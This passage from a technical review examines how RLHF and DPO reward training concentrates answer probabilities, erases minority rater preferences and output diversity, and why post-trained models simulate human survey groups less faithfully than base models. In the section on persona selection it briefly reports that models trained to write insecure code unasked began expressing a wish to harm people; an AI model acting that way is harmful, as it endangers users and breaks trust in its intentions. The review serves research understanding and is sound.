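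*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model whose distribution of predicted scores has several peaks more often when raters disagree more strongly. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), models' predictions of disagreement correlated with the variance of people's ratings at about 0.3 to 0.45 across three datasets. Those models had trouble telling moderate disagreement from strong disagreement.

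### Whose opinions score highest

Researchers can also compare a reward model's scores with the opinions of known groups. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) made this comparison for seven open reward models in 2024. Elle had each model score a survey question paired with each possible answer in turn. Elle then converted the scores into shares that add up to one, using a softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Finally, Elle measured how close these shares were to those of human respondents, with 1 as a perfect match.

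Elle compared reward models with human answers from PRISM and from OpinionQA, a set of 493 questions from American opinion surveys with results for 60 demographic groups. On PRISM, the match with all participants together ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another. The match depended more on the reward model than on the group it was compared with.

The order of the groups was more stable. On OpinionQA, the models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 a year and those who named their party as "Other" also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low. Elle compared the models' orderings using Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The average between pairs of models was 0.67. The models agreed closely on the order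 of income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but much less on education (0.42), ethnicity (0.30) and citizenship (0.05).

It is less clear that the models favour the groups at the top. A reward model that gives all the answers to a survey question similar scores will produce nearly equal shares. Equal shares match a group well when its members are evenly divided, as with the model that answered at random in the town. So for every such model, groups with varied opinions would rank above groups with strong common views, whatever the model had learned from its raters. The survey respondents also did not train these models, so a poor match does not mean that a model failed to learn its own raters' preferences.

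Elle also tried telling the models whom to represent, for example by adding a short biography to the prompt. This hardly changed the scores, and most models matched the target group better without the added text. A reward model trained to judge answers for people in general apparently does not start to model a particular group's preferences when the prompt describes that group.

### The case for pooling

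Merging raters is easiest to defend where they agree. By the definition in *Diverging Preferences*, 61% of the pairs in MultiPref and 76% in HelpSteer2 were not contested, though some were ties. Pooling also helps with some contested pairs, since a rater who overlooked a false statement would presumably be glad to be outvoted by those who noticed it. InstructGPT also succeeded with raters who had contributed no training data, which suggests that much of what people want from an assistant is shared.

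When people disagree, an assistant that gives everyone the same reply has to choose one, and Borda's rule is a reasonable way to do so. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the rule never ranks an answer below one that everybody likes less, although it can overrule a majority. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broad acceptability over strong support from a narrower majority. In the street example, it chooses the trial, as many town councils would. Nobody ranks the trial last, while 40% of raters rank permanent closure last.

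Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a condition under which the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average benefit. Roughly, people's individual differences have to vary in the same way for every answer. This might hold for small differences in taste, but it fails in their example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income Americans pay for college, so the reward model gives answers that mention them lower scores. This benefits the majority slightly but greatly harms the students who need the grants. Comparisons don't record how much a choice matters to someone. The researchers add that giving the most weight to whoever feels most strongly could also be dangerous.

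A developer who needs a single reply can still merge the raters' preferences outside the reward model. Some newer reward models take the rater as an input. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that even without that, a developer could train a model to predict what share of raters prefers each answer to each other answer, then apply a voting rule. In the street example, those shares would be 60%, 60% and 100%. Borda's rule would pick the trial and Copeland's would pick closure, and the developer could switch between them without retraining the model.

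## What reward training does to the model's answer probabilities

When raters split 60/40 between two answers, a well-fitted reward model scores the majority's favourite only slightly higher. Reinforcement learning can then turn that small difference in score into a very large difference in how often the assistant gives each answer.

### The best trade-off between reward and penalty

Most RLHF training looks for the answer probabilities that maximize

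average of r(y) − β × average of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here y is an answer to some prompt and r(y) is its score. The model in training gives that answer with probability π(y), and the reference model gives it with probability π_ref(y). Both averages are over answers that the model in training writes. The second average, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, penalizes moving away from the reference model, and β (beta) sets the weight of that penalty.

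At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that r(y) − β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Setting it equal for answers A and B and rearranging gives

π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap that fits a pair is log(a/(1−a)), where a is the share of raters who prefer A. So

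π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (a/(1−a))^(1/β)

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) shows that perfect DPO training ends at the same point.

Suppose 60% of raters prefer "yes" to "no" on closing the main street, and the reference model gives each answer half the time. The raters' odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With β = 1, the trained model's odds are also 1.5, so it says "yes" 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, and it says "yes" about 98% of the time. According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With equal starting odds, the formula gives:

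| Raters who prefer "yes" | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | Practically 100% |

These figures are for scores on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so the table does not apply directly to a recipe that rescales its rewards.

The same calculation applies to the three replies about the street, whose fitted scores were 1.55 for the trial closure, 1.24 for permanent closure and 0 for leaving the street open. With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, the assistant would recommend the trial about 96% of the time, permanent closure about 4% of the time, and leaving the street open less than once in a million replies. The reinforcement learning step therefore almost eliminates the other two replies, including the one that most raters ranked first.

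The trained model's probabilities also depend on the reference model's starting odds. If the reference model gives "no" 90% of the time, a 60% majority for "yes" produces "yes" only 14% of the time with β = 1, and about 86% with β = 0.1. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the trained model reproduces the raters' shares only if β is 1 and the reference model starts out even. It calls the extreme case, in which the minority's answer almost disappears, preference collapse. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) adds that if two answers have equal scores, however high, the reference model's odds between them carry over unchanged for any β, so an answer that started out much rarer than the other stays much rarer.

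The concentrated distribution comes from the training objective itself and can occur even with an accurate reward model and a sound algorithm, so Slocum and colleagues change the objective. They split the penalty into one part that keeps the model close to the reference model and another that rewards variety. If the variety part has the right weight and the reference model gives each answer the same probability, the trained model gives answers in proportion to the raters' votes.

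In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a setting between this one and standard training worked best. They suggest that one reason is that some disagreement is error. Raters of HH-RLHF disagree on about 37% of comparisons, and making the model favor the majority's choice more strongly removes mistakes much as a majority vote would. This helps with factual questions and is a problem only if someone wants the assistant's answers to show how people's views are divided.

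### A taste for typical text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, so in practice two equally good answers don't get equal scores and keep their starting odds relative to each other, as they should. The paper calls this preference typicality bias and connects it to older findings in psychology, such as people's tendency to like things more after repeated exposure.

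They write the score as the answer's real usefulness plus a bonus for typicality, t × log π_ref(y), where t is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the optimum gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + t/β) × e^(usefulness/β)

If several answers are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. Suppose the reference model produces one coffee joke 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and raters find them equally funny. With t and β both at 0.1, the power is 2, so the odds of the first joke over the second rise from 9:1 to 81:1, and its share rises to almost 99%.

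To check for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness score. The answer with the higher per-token probability under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of t was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

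I would not read those two numbers as values for the formula, though.

The estimates come from per-token probabilities, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Matching answers on correctness also does not rule out other explanations, since a clear, well-organized answer may be both more typical and more helpful. The evidence that a bias of this kind exists is stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

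### Other questions have other answers

The formula applies to each prompt separately. If the model is asked "Should the town close the main street?", training may push it almost entirely towards one answer, such as "yes". If it is asked "What percentage of residents would say yes?" and a poll has found that 60% would, raters who knew the poll would prefer "60%", and the same training would make the model nearly certain of that figure. So the derivation concerns which answer the assistant gives, and does not by itself prove that the model can't report or imitate other people's preferences when asked.

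Training on one prompt can still affect answers to another, because the model uses the same parameters for both. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much knowledge survives, and some clearly does. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each, instead of one answer at a time. They tested this on poems by the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open model with published checkpoints. The base model's poems scored 45.4% for variety, where 100% is the maximum. After DPO, poems from ordinary requests scored 10.8%, while poems from requests for several answers with probabilities scored around 30%.

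*Verbalized Sampling* also reports that when Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, those probabilities were close to how often each name appears in a large body of web text. This is knowledge of how often names appear in text, which may or may not match what people would choose.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also reports that models could describe the correct distribution but did not sample from it. On prompts where the options should have come up equally often, more than 94% of calls returned the same option.

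### How often tuned models rank answers correctly

The formula assumes perfect training. To see how far real models were from that, Chen, Malladi and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the raters' preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. On common preference datasets, most of the tuned models they tested in 2024 scored below 60%. On one dataset, four of them, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored 40–42%. Perfect training would have given a median accuracy of 93–99%, depending on the model.

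Answer length helps explain the scores below 50%. A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so it shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of one half, a 20-token answer has a probability of about one in a million and a 40-token answer about one in a trillion. Raters usually prefer the longer answer, which puts the preferred answer at a large disadvantage. Correcting for length raised the four models' scores to 53–54%, but Chen and colleagues caution that this may mean little in practice, because nobody knows how to sample from the corrected probabilities.

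Part of the remaining gap may come from how the ideal is calculated. When all of a pair's raters agreed, the calculation treats the preference as almost certain, even though a handful of votes is too few to show that.

Ranking accuracy also differs from reward accuracy, which developers report more often. For a model trained with DPO, reward accuracy is the share of answer pairs in which training multiplied the preferred answer's probability under the reference model by a larger factor than the rejected answer's. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 1% and the rejected answer 10%, and training changes these to 2% and 8%. This pair counts as a success for reward accuracy because the preferred answer's probability doubled and the rejected answer's fell, but it counts as a failure for ranking accuracy because the model is still four times as likely to give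 the rejected answer.

This difference explains why DPO rarely reverses a wrong ranking. Its loss depends on how much the model has changed from the reference model, so every pair starts with the same loss, about 0.69, whether or not the model ranks it correctly. Training can then lower the loss substantially by widening the probability gap in pairs the model already ranks correctly.

If the 40-token answer is preferred and the 20-token answer is rejected, the reference model favours the rejected answer by about a million to one. With β = 0.1, the preferred answer becomes the more probable one only when the loss on that pair falls to about 0.22, and by then the training signal from the pair has dropped to 40% of its initial strength. Even perfect training might not reverse the order. A 60% majority for the longer answer multiplies its odds by only 58, and it takes an 80% majority to multiply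 them by a million, which makes the two answers about equally probable.

Chen and colleagues observed this in three models they trained on HH-RLHF. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked training pairs had flipped to the correct order by the time it began to overfit.

Later work has built on this result and qualified it. In *FocalPO*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave extra weight to wrongly ranked pairs, which produced worse models than ordinary DPO. Giving more weight to pairs the model already ranked correctly did better. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), all the models trained on rankings of several answers ordered answers better than their untrained versions did. Preference training can therefore improve a model's ordering, at least when the data contain full rankings.

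DPO can also fail for reasons unrelated to length. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a synthetic example with three answers and a model too simple to represent every possible set of probabilities for them. DPO ranked the best answer first when the data contained ten comparisons of each pair, but last when one pair had fifty comparisons and the others had five each. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes a case where the loss improves while the model moves to a third, much worse answer that never appeared in the comparisons.

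When a tuned model's ranking accuracy is low, the probability it gives to a text is a poor guide to how much the raters liked that text. The model can still be a good assistant. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and they found that late in training it could rise while a judge liked the model's own answers less.

### Where the variety goes

If training on preferences were the main reason that assistants give such uniform answers, most of the variety should disappear during that stage. Some open models come with a checkpoint from each training stage, so researchers can check whether it does.

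Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) did this for the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One line of models, Think, learns to reason at length before answering, and its instruction tuning used reasoning written by just two other models. The other line, Instruct, answers directly and was trained on a broader mixture of data.

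*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used a simpler test with 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each checkpoint answered every request 20 times, and Parikh calculated the entropy of the answers, which is higher when they are more spread out. The table shows both sets of results as the share of the base model's variety that remained.

| Model and test | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After final reinforcement learning |
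|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 15 tasks (Karouzos and colleagues) | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, one-word answers (Parikh) | 42% | 36% | 34% |
| Olmo 3 7B, one-word answers (Parikh) | 62% | 49% | 47% |
| Tülu 3 8B, one-word answers (Parikh) | 75% | 73% | 77% |

In the Think line, instruction tuning caused nearly all the loss of variety. The Instruct line is harder to interpret because its developers started from the Think model after instruction tuning, when variety had already fallen to 38%. Training on broader data brought variety back up to 62%, and DPO then removed almost all of that gain. DPO thus had a small effect in the Think line and a large one in the Instruct line, depending on the data and on how much variety remained.

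Parikh's results point mostly to instruction tuning as the reason models give such similar answers. But some of the variety in base models' answers is just failure to answer the question, since they don't reliably follow instructions. Base models also have favourites already. When Parikh compared the probabilities of about six common answers per category, the base models gave the highest probability to the most popular answer among 105 AI models in 56–68% of categories, against 17% expected by chance. Instruction tuning seems to make a model stick to a favourite it picked up in pretraining. People's answers are less uniform. "Oak" made up 95% of the 105 models' answers for a tree, but only 31% of first answers in an American study of students.

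In other measurements, preference training accounts for more of the loss of variety. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) found in *I've Seen How This Goes* that variety fell at every stage for an earlier Olmo model. The variety of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 fell from 20.8% after instruction tuning to 10.8% after DPO. But *The Alignment Tax* (2026) found hardly any loss in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, where ten answers to a question formed about nine distinct groups at every stage.

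Similarity *between* models is a separate matter. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers were already strikingly similar after instruction tuning in both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), however, found that different models' answers kept growing closer in meaning during preference training.

Less variety can also mean fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues found that on one set of programming problems, 38% of the lost variety came from narrowing among correct answers, and the rest came from the loss of wrong answers. On a test of following precise instructions, by contrast, 83% came from narrowing among correct answers. Both lines also wrote stories that an AI judge preferred to the base model's more than 97% of the time, though the stories were much more alike.

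RLHF in the strict sense is therefore not always the cause of lost variety. These pipelines provide little evidence about its effect, because their last stage rewards checkable answers without human judgments, and some of the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct came from a GPT model acting as judge. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to destroy variety either. When the Olmo developers applied it to the base model without the other stages, the model kept 93% of its variety.

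*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) provides a closer test by comparing DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm most associated with RLHF. Both started from an instruction-tuned model that scored 2.35 on a measure of how widely its outputs spread. DPO lowered the score to 2.17 and PPO to 2.19.

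## Answering as members of a group

Post-training makes a model's replies more alike when it answers as an assistant. Simulated surveys depend on a model giving varied answers when it plays different people, but in most comparisons a post-trained model imitates people less accurately than its base model. The difference varies greatly by task, and the post-trained model does better on a few.

### From prompt to percentages

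Suppose a researcher wants to use emulation to learn how Democrats describe their household finances. For base models, Grief-Albert and colleagues wrote the opening of an interview. The interviewer asks about the participant's politics, the participant answers "I am a Democrat", the interviewer asks about the household's finances, and the text stops where the reply should begin. The researchers told post-trained models to answer as a person with the attribute "Democrat" would.

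Each model answered every question 100 times in free text, without seeing the survey's answer options. Another language model then matched each reply to the closest option or rejected it as unusable. A researcher labelled 200 of the replies by hand and agreed with this second model on 74% of them. About 79–87% of the base models' replies were usable, depending on the model. The simulated distribution is the share of usable replies under each option, and the error is its distance from the real survey's distribution.

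A common shortcut is to read the probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters, but models tend to favour certain letters or positions regardless of the options' content. Free-text answers avoid this problem, but the model that matches them to the options makes mistakes. Grief-Albert and colleagues also tried the shortcut on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The base model was closer to the human answers than its post-trained version at every size, so the choice of method does not explain their main result.

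### Early silicon samples

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed using language models as stand-ins for particular human groups. They gave GPT-3 short first-person backstories built from the details of real survey respondents, a method they called silicon sampling. They argued that GPT-3 had many biases rather than one overall bias, and that these varied with the kind of person described in the prompt, much as opinions vary between groups of people.

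To answer as members of a group, a model needs what "Out of One, Many" calls "algorithmic fidelity". This is how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in the model mirror those in human groups. A model has to meet four criteria. Its text should pass for a person's, fit the person described in the prompt, and follow naturally from the prompt. Its answers, taken together, should also show the same patterns as human answers.

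In one test, researchers had GPT-3 answer as American partisans and list four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans. Human coders found its words very similar in tone and content to those of real respondents. The researchers used a version of GPT-3 that was close to a base model.

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared base models with models trained on human feedback. They built OpinionQA, whose full version has 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, and compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans. They took the probabilities each model gave to the answer letters and used Wasserstein distance to score how closely these matched each group's answers, from 0 to 1 for a perfect match.

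OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.801 for how well it matched people earning under $30,000 a year and 0.777 for those earning $100,000 or more. The model text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, scored 0.692 and 0.708. It matched both groups less well, but it matched the higher earners better than the lower earners. Its scores were also lower than davinci's for every ideological group, with the smallest drops for liberals and the very liberal.

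On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it gave President Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Its answers resembled the most common answer among liberals and moderates and didn't reflect anyone in those groups who disagreed. Someone who checked only whether the model picked the majority answer would have concluded that it represented Democrats very well.

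OpenAI's feedback-tuned models best matched the opinions of liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. InstructGPT's contractors were also mostly young and educated. Santurkar and colleagues still warn against concluding that the models had picked up their raters' opinions, because OpenAI had not published who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's feedback-tuned model also still behaved much like the base models.

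The base models' better scores also call for some caution, because ada, the smallest base model in the study, scored highest for every income and ideological group. A small model is unlikely to have learned the most about American opinion. It may have spread its probability widely across the answer options, which earns a good score wherever people are divided.

The researchers then tried steering the models to answer 500 contentious questions as members of 22 groups. Each prompt identified the group through an answer to an earlier survey question, a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member, and the researchers counted whichever method worked best on each question. Even with this generous scoring, most models moved only modestly closer to the target group. They improved by a similar amount for every group, so the groups they had matched worst were still matched worst. Only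 ada did not improve.

### The same survey with and without post-training

The models in OpinionQA differed in size, developer and training data, so Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with post-trained versions of the same models. They used 59 questions that Pew had asked about economic issues in 2019, each with four possible answers. The models simulated the general public and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, the very liberal, the very conservative, people with high incomes, and Protestants. The models also did the estimation task, this time with the answer options shown.

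The table gives the TVD from the human answers, averaged over the seven conditions. A guess of 25% for every option scores 0.271.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B (post-trained version: 3.1) | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

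The base model was the better emulator in every pair and condition. About 27 of every hundred people simulated by the base 32-billion-parameter Olmo would have to change their answer to match the survey, compared with about 43 for the post-trained version. The post-trained model was better at estimation in the two larger pairs, while the two 7-billion-parameter models were nearly level. Claude Opus 4.6, which has no available base version, had an estimation error of only 0.142.

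The base models did much worse against the even guess, beating it in only 11 of 21 cases, and the post-trained models never beat it. All three base models beat it for Democrats and the very liberal, but none did for Republicans or the very conservative.

TVD slightly understates how well emulation works here, because with about 85 usable replies per question, a perfect emulator would still have an error of around 0.07 from sampling alone, while an even guess has no sampling error. On Wasserstein distance, which penalizes near misses less than distant ones, the base models beat the even guess in 20 of 21 cases. They often put people at about the right point on a scale but get the exact shares wrong.

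The researchers also checked whether the models reproduced the similarities between groups. They measured the distance between every two groups' answers, both for people and for each model. Compared with the distances between people, those in the base models were about 70% as large, and those in the post-trained models were roughly twice as large. If 75% of the town's residents under thirty and 35% of its shopkeepers want to close the main street, the gap between them is 40 percentage points. At those ratios, a base model would show a gap of about 28 points, and a post-trained model a gap of about 80.

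Base models also did better at ranking the group differences from smallest to largest. Their rank correlations with the human order were 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models. But the larger Olmo base model and its post-trained version were almost equal, at 0.61 and 0.59. In that pair, post-training exaggerated the differences between groups but barely changed their order.

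*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found similar exaggeration in eight post-trained models that played people with assigned traits. The models that followed their descriptions most faithfully exaggerated the differences between people the most. A simulated person can therefore fit its description closely but make the simulated population less realistic.

American parties and ideologies are also unusually easy groups to imitate, because people write so often about what these groups think. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated people with a Korean survey. The simulated people got the direction of the difference between two demographic groups right in 49 of 110 cases and wrong in 51, with ten ties.

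These results come from fairly small open models. Developers do not release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders cannot check whether the same trade-off exists in those. However, *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples simulated with GPT-5.4, a post-trained model, still differed meaningfully from human samples.

### Predicting what people did in experiments

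A survey collects only a few answers per person, and they can't be right or wrong. Psychology experiments record long series of choices, including mistakes. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduces Psych-201, a dataset of such experiments with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Each entry is a written transcript of one person's session. In one, a participant who has to decide whether strings of letters are English words correctly rejects "bunkpunk" but wrongly rejects "seaplane".

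The researchers gave the models the transcript up to each response and recorded the probability they assigned to the response the person actually gave. The error is the negative logarithm of that probability, as in reward model training. This tests predictions of individual responses, whereas a survey comparison tests only the totals.

Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families with their post-trained versions. The base model did better in almost every comparison. They measured the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the individual values. The average d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step, and 0.07 for models extended to process images.

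These effects are small by the convention in psychology, which calls a d of 0.2 small. If the errors followed bell curves, a d of 0.14 would mean that a randomly chosen error from the reasoning model is larger than one from its base model about 54% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The result is more striking for its consistency than its size. The averages cover very different experiments, and the losses were largest in those on language and on reasoning.

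The gap has grown with each generation of Qwen models. For instruction-tuned versions, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so newer assistants may be no worse than older ones at predicting people, but they have not improved as much as their base models.

Binz and colleagues also tested whether it helps to know who the participant is. They added interview questions and answers before each transcript, giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnosis and questionnaire scores, where available. This had almost no effect (d ranged from −0.02 to 0.02), even in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

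The transcript may be part of the reason. By the middle of a session, the model has seen dozens of the participant's own choices, which probably predict the next choice better than age or nationality does. A survey simulation usually has no such record, so descriptions could still be useful there.

### Where post-trained models do better

Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, compared base and post-trained versions of six open models and concluded that neither type is always better for silicon sampling.

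The first test was whether the models would answer as a member of a group. The prompt was an unfinished statement by someone who names their own group, says whether they like, dislike or have no feelings about another group, and is about to give their opinion of it. Given the same text as base models, post-trained models moralised in about 40% of their replies and made remarks as an AI assistant in two thirds. Base models did either in about 1% of replies. Adding an instruction not to editorialise or respond as an assistant reduced the share of replies with assistant remarks to just under a quarter.

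Even with that instruction, post-trained models gave an opinion consistent with the assigned attitude only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for base models. The gap was widest when the person was supposed to dislike the other group. A third of the prompts called for dislike. About a third of the base models' replies were negative, but only 9% of the post-trained models' replies were, so a researcher using post-trained models to study prejudice would find far too little of it.

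The post-trained models' disadvantage largely disappeared on milder subjects. When asked what the same simulated people thought of cargo shorts, these models were slightly more likely to give an opinion and to keep it consistent with the prompt. They were also slightly more consistent when the prompt assigned the person a neutral attitude toward a group.

This first test had no human answers to compare with. In a second test, Lyman and colleagues repeated the task of describing Democrats and Republicans in four words, using profiles of 1,322 real respondents. Refusals almost vanished, although the task was still about how people see groups they may dislike. Post-trained models were generally better at giving four words and then stopping, while most base models kept writing. One pair of models failed the task so often that the researchers dropped it.

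In the remaining five pairs, post-trained models mentioned social groups less often than base models, which brought them closer to the human answers. In most cases, a reader could also identify the simulated person's party from the post-trained model's words about as well as for real people, which was harder with the base models' words. The base models' words were too negative, but post-training made them not negative enough. It also made the words less extreme, which moved them further from real people's. Real respondents used more negative and extreme words about Republicans than about Democrats. The base models reproduced this difference, and the post-trained models greatly reduced it.

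Removing a partisan difference is an error in a simulation of how Americans see the parties, though it may well be good in an assistant that talks to both parties.

### People who differ, or one person who wavers

A simulated population can vary a lot but in the wrong way, for example if its members all waver where real people hold firm and opposing views. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) asked each simulated person the same question twice to test whether the simulated people differ from each other in a stable way.

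In one task, people had picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words in two separate rounds. A person's two choices for a word were usually closer to each other than to other people's choices, which shows that people differ in their associations rather than picking at random. The researchers scored this difference, and people averaged 15.82. They then had models name colours as 150 simulated people. In a second task, the models judged which of two animals, or two politicians, was more similar to a third. The researchers then estimated how likely it was that the population held more than one concept of each.

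No model matched human diversity on the colours, and only a few did on the concepts. Describing each simulated person's race, gender, home, age and job did not make up the difference. Adding an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, or one with its words scrambled, increased the models' diversity more than these descriptions did. Much of the added diversity therefore seems to have come from changing the prompt rather than from who the simulated person was.

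Most of the models came in pairs. Both models in a pair had learned to follow instructions, but only one had then been trained on preferences. That model's diversity was generally similar or lower. On average, its colour score was 0.495 lower, a difference of about 3% of the human value, and its probability of several concepts was about eight percentage points lower. The other studies found a change in the same direction, but preference training explains only a small part of the difference between models and people.

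The study provides even less evidence about human feedback. Four of its five pairs used feedback from AI models. The fifth compared Llama 2 with its chat version, which Meta had trained on human judgments, but the untuned Llama gave so many invalid answers that the researchers had to leave it out.

### Why post-training makes emulation worse

The simplest explanation is that post-training narrows a model's output, whichever person it is asked to answer as. In the economic survey, the post-trained models' replies to a question shared 8 to 14 times as many word pairs with each other as the base models' replies did, even though the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 1.5, which makes less probable words more likely. The narrowing also occurs on factual questions. *The Alignment Tax* tested the same Qwen3 14B models on questions about common misconceptions, and ten answers fell into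 an average of 9.3 distinct groups for the base model and 3.6 for the post-trained one.

Narrowing can also exaggerate the differences between groups, even if the model has learned no stereotypes about them. Among the residents under thirty, 75% want to close the street, compared with 35% of the shopkeepers. If training cubes the odds of "yes" in each group, the shares become 96% and 14%. The gap grows from 40 points to about 83, which is roughly the doubling that Grief-Albert and colleagues found. When large majorities of both groups agree, the same process brings them closer. For example, 90% and 80% would become 99.9% and 98.5%.

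But narrowing can't be the whole explanation. If post-training only raised the probability of each model's most likely response, that response would stay the same and match people's choices as often as before. In the experiments with a fixed set of choices, Binz and colleagues found that the post-trained models' accuracy was also lower, so post-training had changed which response was most likely.

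A second explanation is that a post-trained model always plays an assistant, who then plays somebody else. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out in detail the view this draws on. In this view, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, because predicting a forum thread or a novel requires some idea of who is writing or speaking. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Part of the evidence comes from odd side effects of training. For example, models trained to write insecure code when users hadn't asked for it also began to express a wish to harm people, as if training had selected a malicious character.

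Grief-Albert and colleagues apply this idea to surveys. A base model asked to continue an interview with a Democrat can draw on the many Democrats in its training text. A post-trained model may instead answer as the Assistant imitating a Democrat, and repeated imitations will resemble each other. When asked to estimate how a group would answer, the Assistant only has to answer a factual question helpfully, which post-training prepares it to do.

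Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, describe the base model's side of this as a mixture:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(speaker | conversation) × P(reply | speaker, conversation), summed over possible speakers

When the conversation reveals little about the speaker, many speakers are possible and the replies vary widely. Each further detail narrows the range. Kang and colleagues argue that after post-training, the speaker's personality barely depends on the conversation, because it is always the Assistant's.

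Kang and colleagues compared how well base and instruction-tuned models continued real conversations, from Reddit threads to chats with AI. For the base models, human replies were about as predictable as the models' own, as one would expect if both came from the same distribution. For the instruction-tuned models, the models' own replies were very predictable and the human ones much less so. The researchers also had a base model write several candidate replies and an instruction-tuned model choose one without editing it. This combination gave the best overall accuracy and diversity in their experiments and kept the base model's replies on topic.

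The assistant remarks in Lyman and colleagues' first test fit the persona explanation well, since the model is openly answering as the Assistant in those replies. Psych-201 also offers some support, because post-trained models predicted people worse when the researchers put the transcript into the chat format that normally introduces the Assistant. But post-trained models still did worse than base models on a plain transcript with no assistant in it. Either the Assistant persona persists even when nothing in the transcript calls for it, or something else also makes the predictions worse.

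Most of the other evidence fits both explanations. Plain narrowing also predicts poor emulation and good estimation, because a question about percentages has one right answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest looking inside the models to see whether they simulate different people through the same internal representations. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely their model accounts for assistants.

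The third explanation is that post-training pushes models towards correct answers, while people often give wrong ones. The participant who rejected "seaplane" made a mistake that an assistant should not make. This could explain why accuracy falls, why it falls most for reasoning models, and why the gap is large in experiments on reasoning, where people rely on shortcuts.

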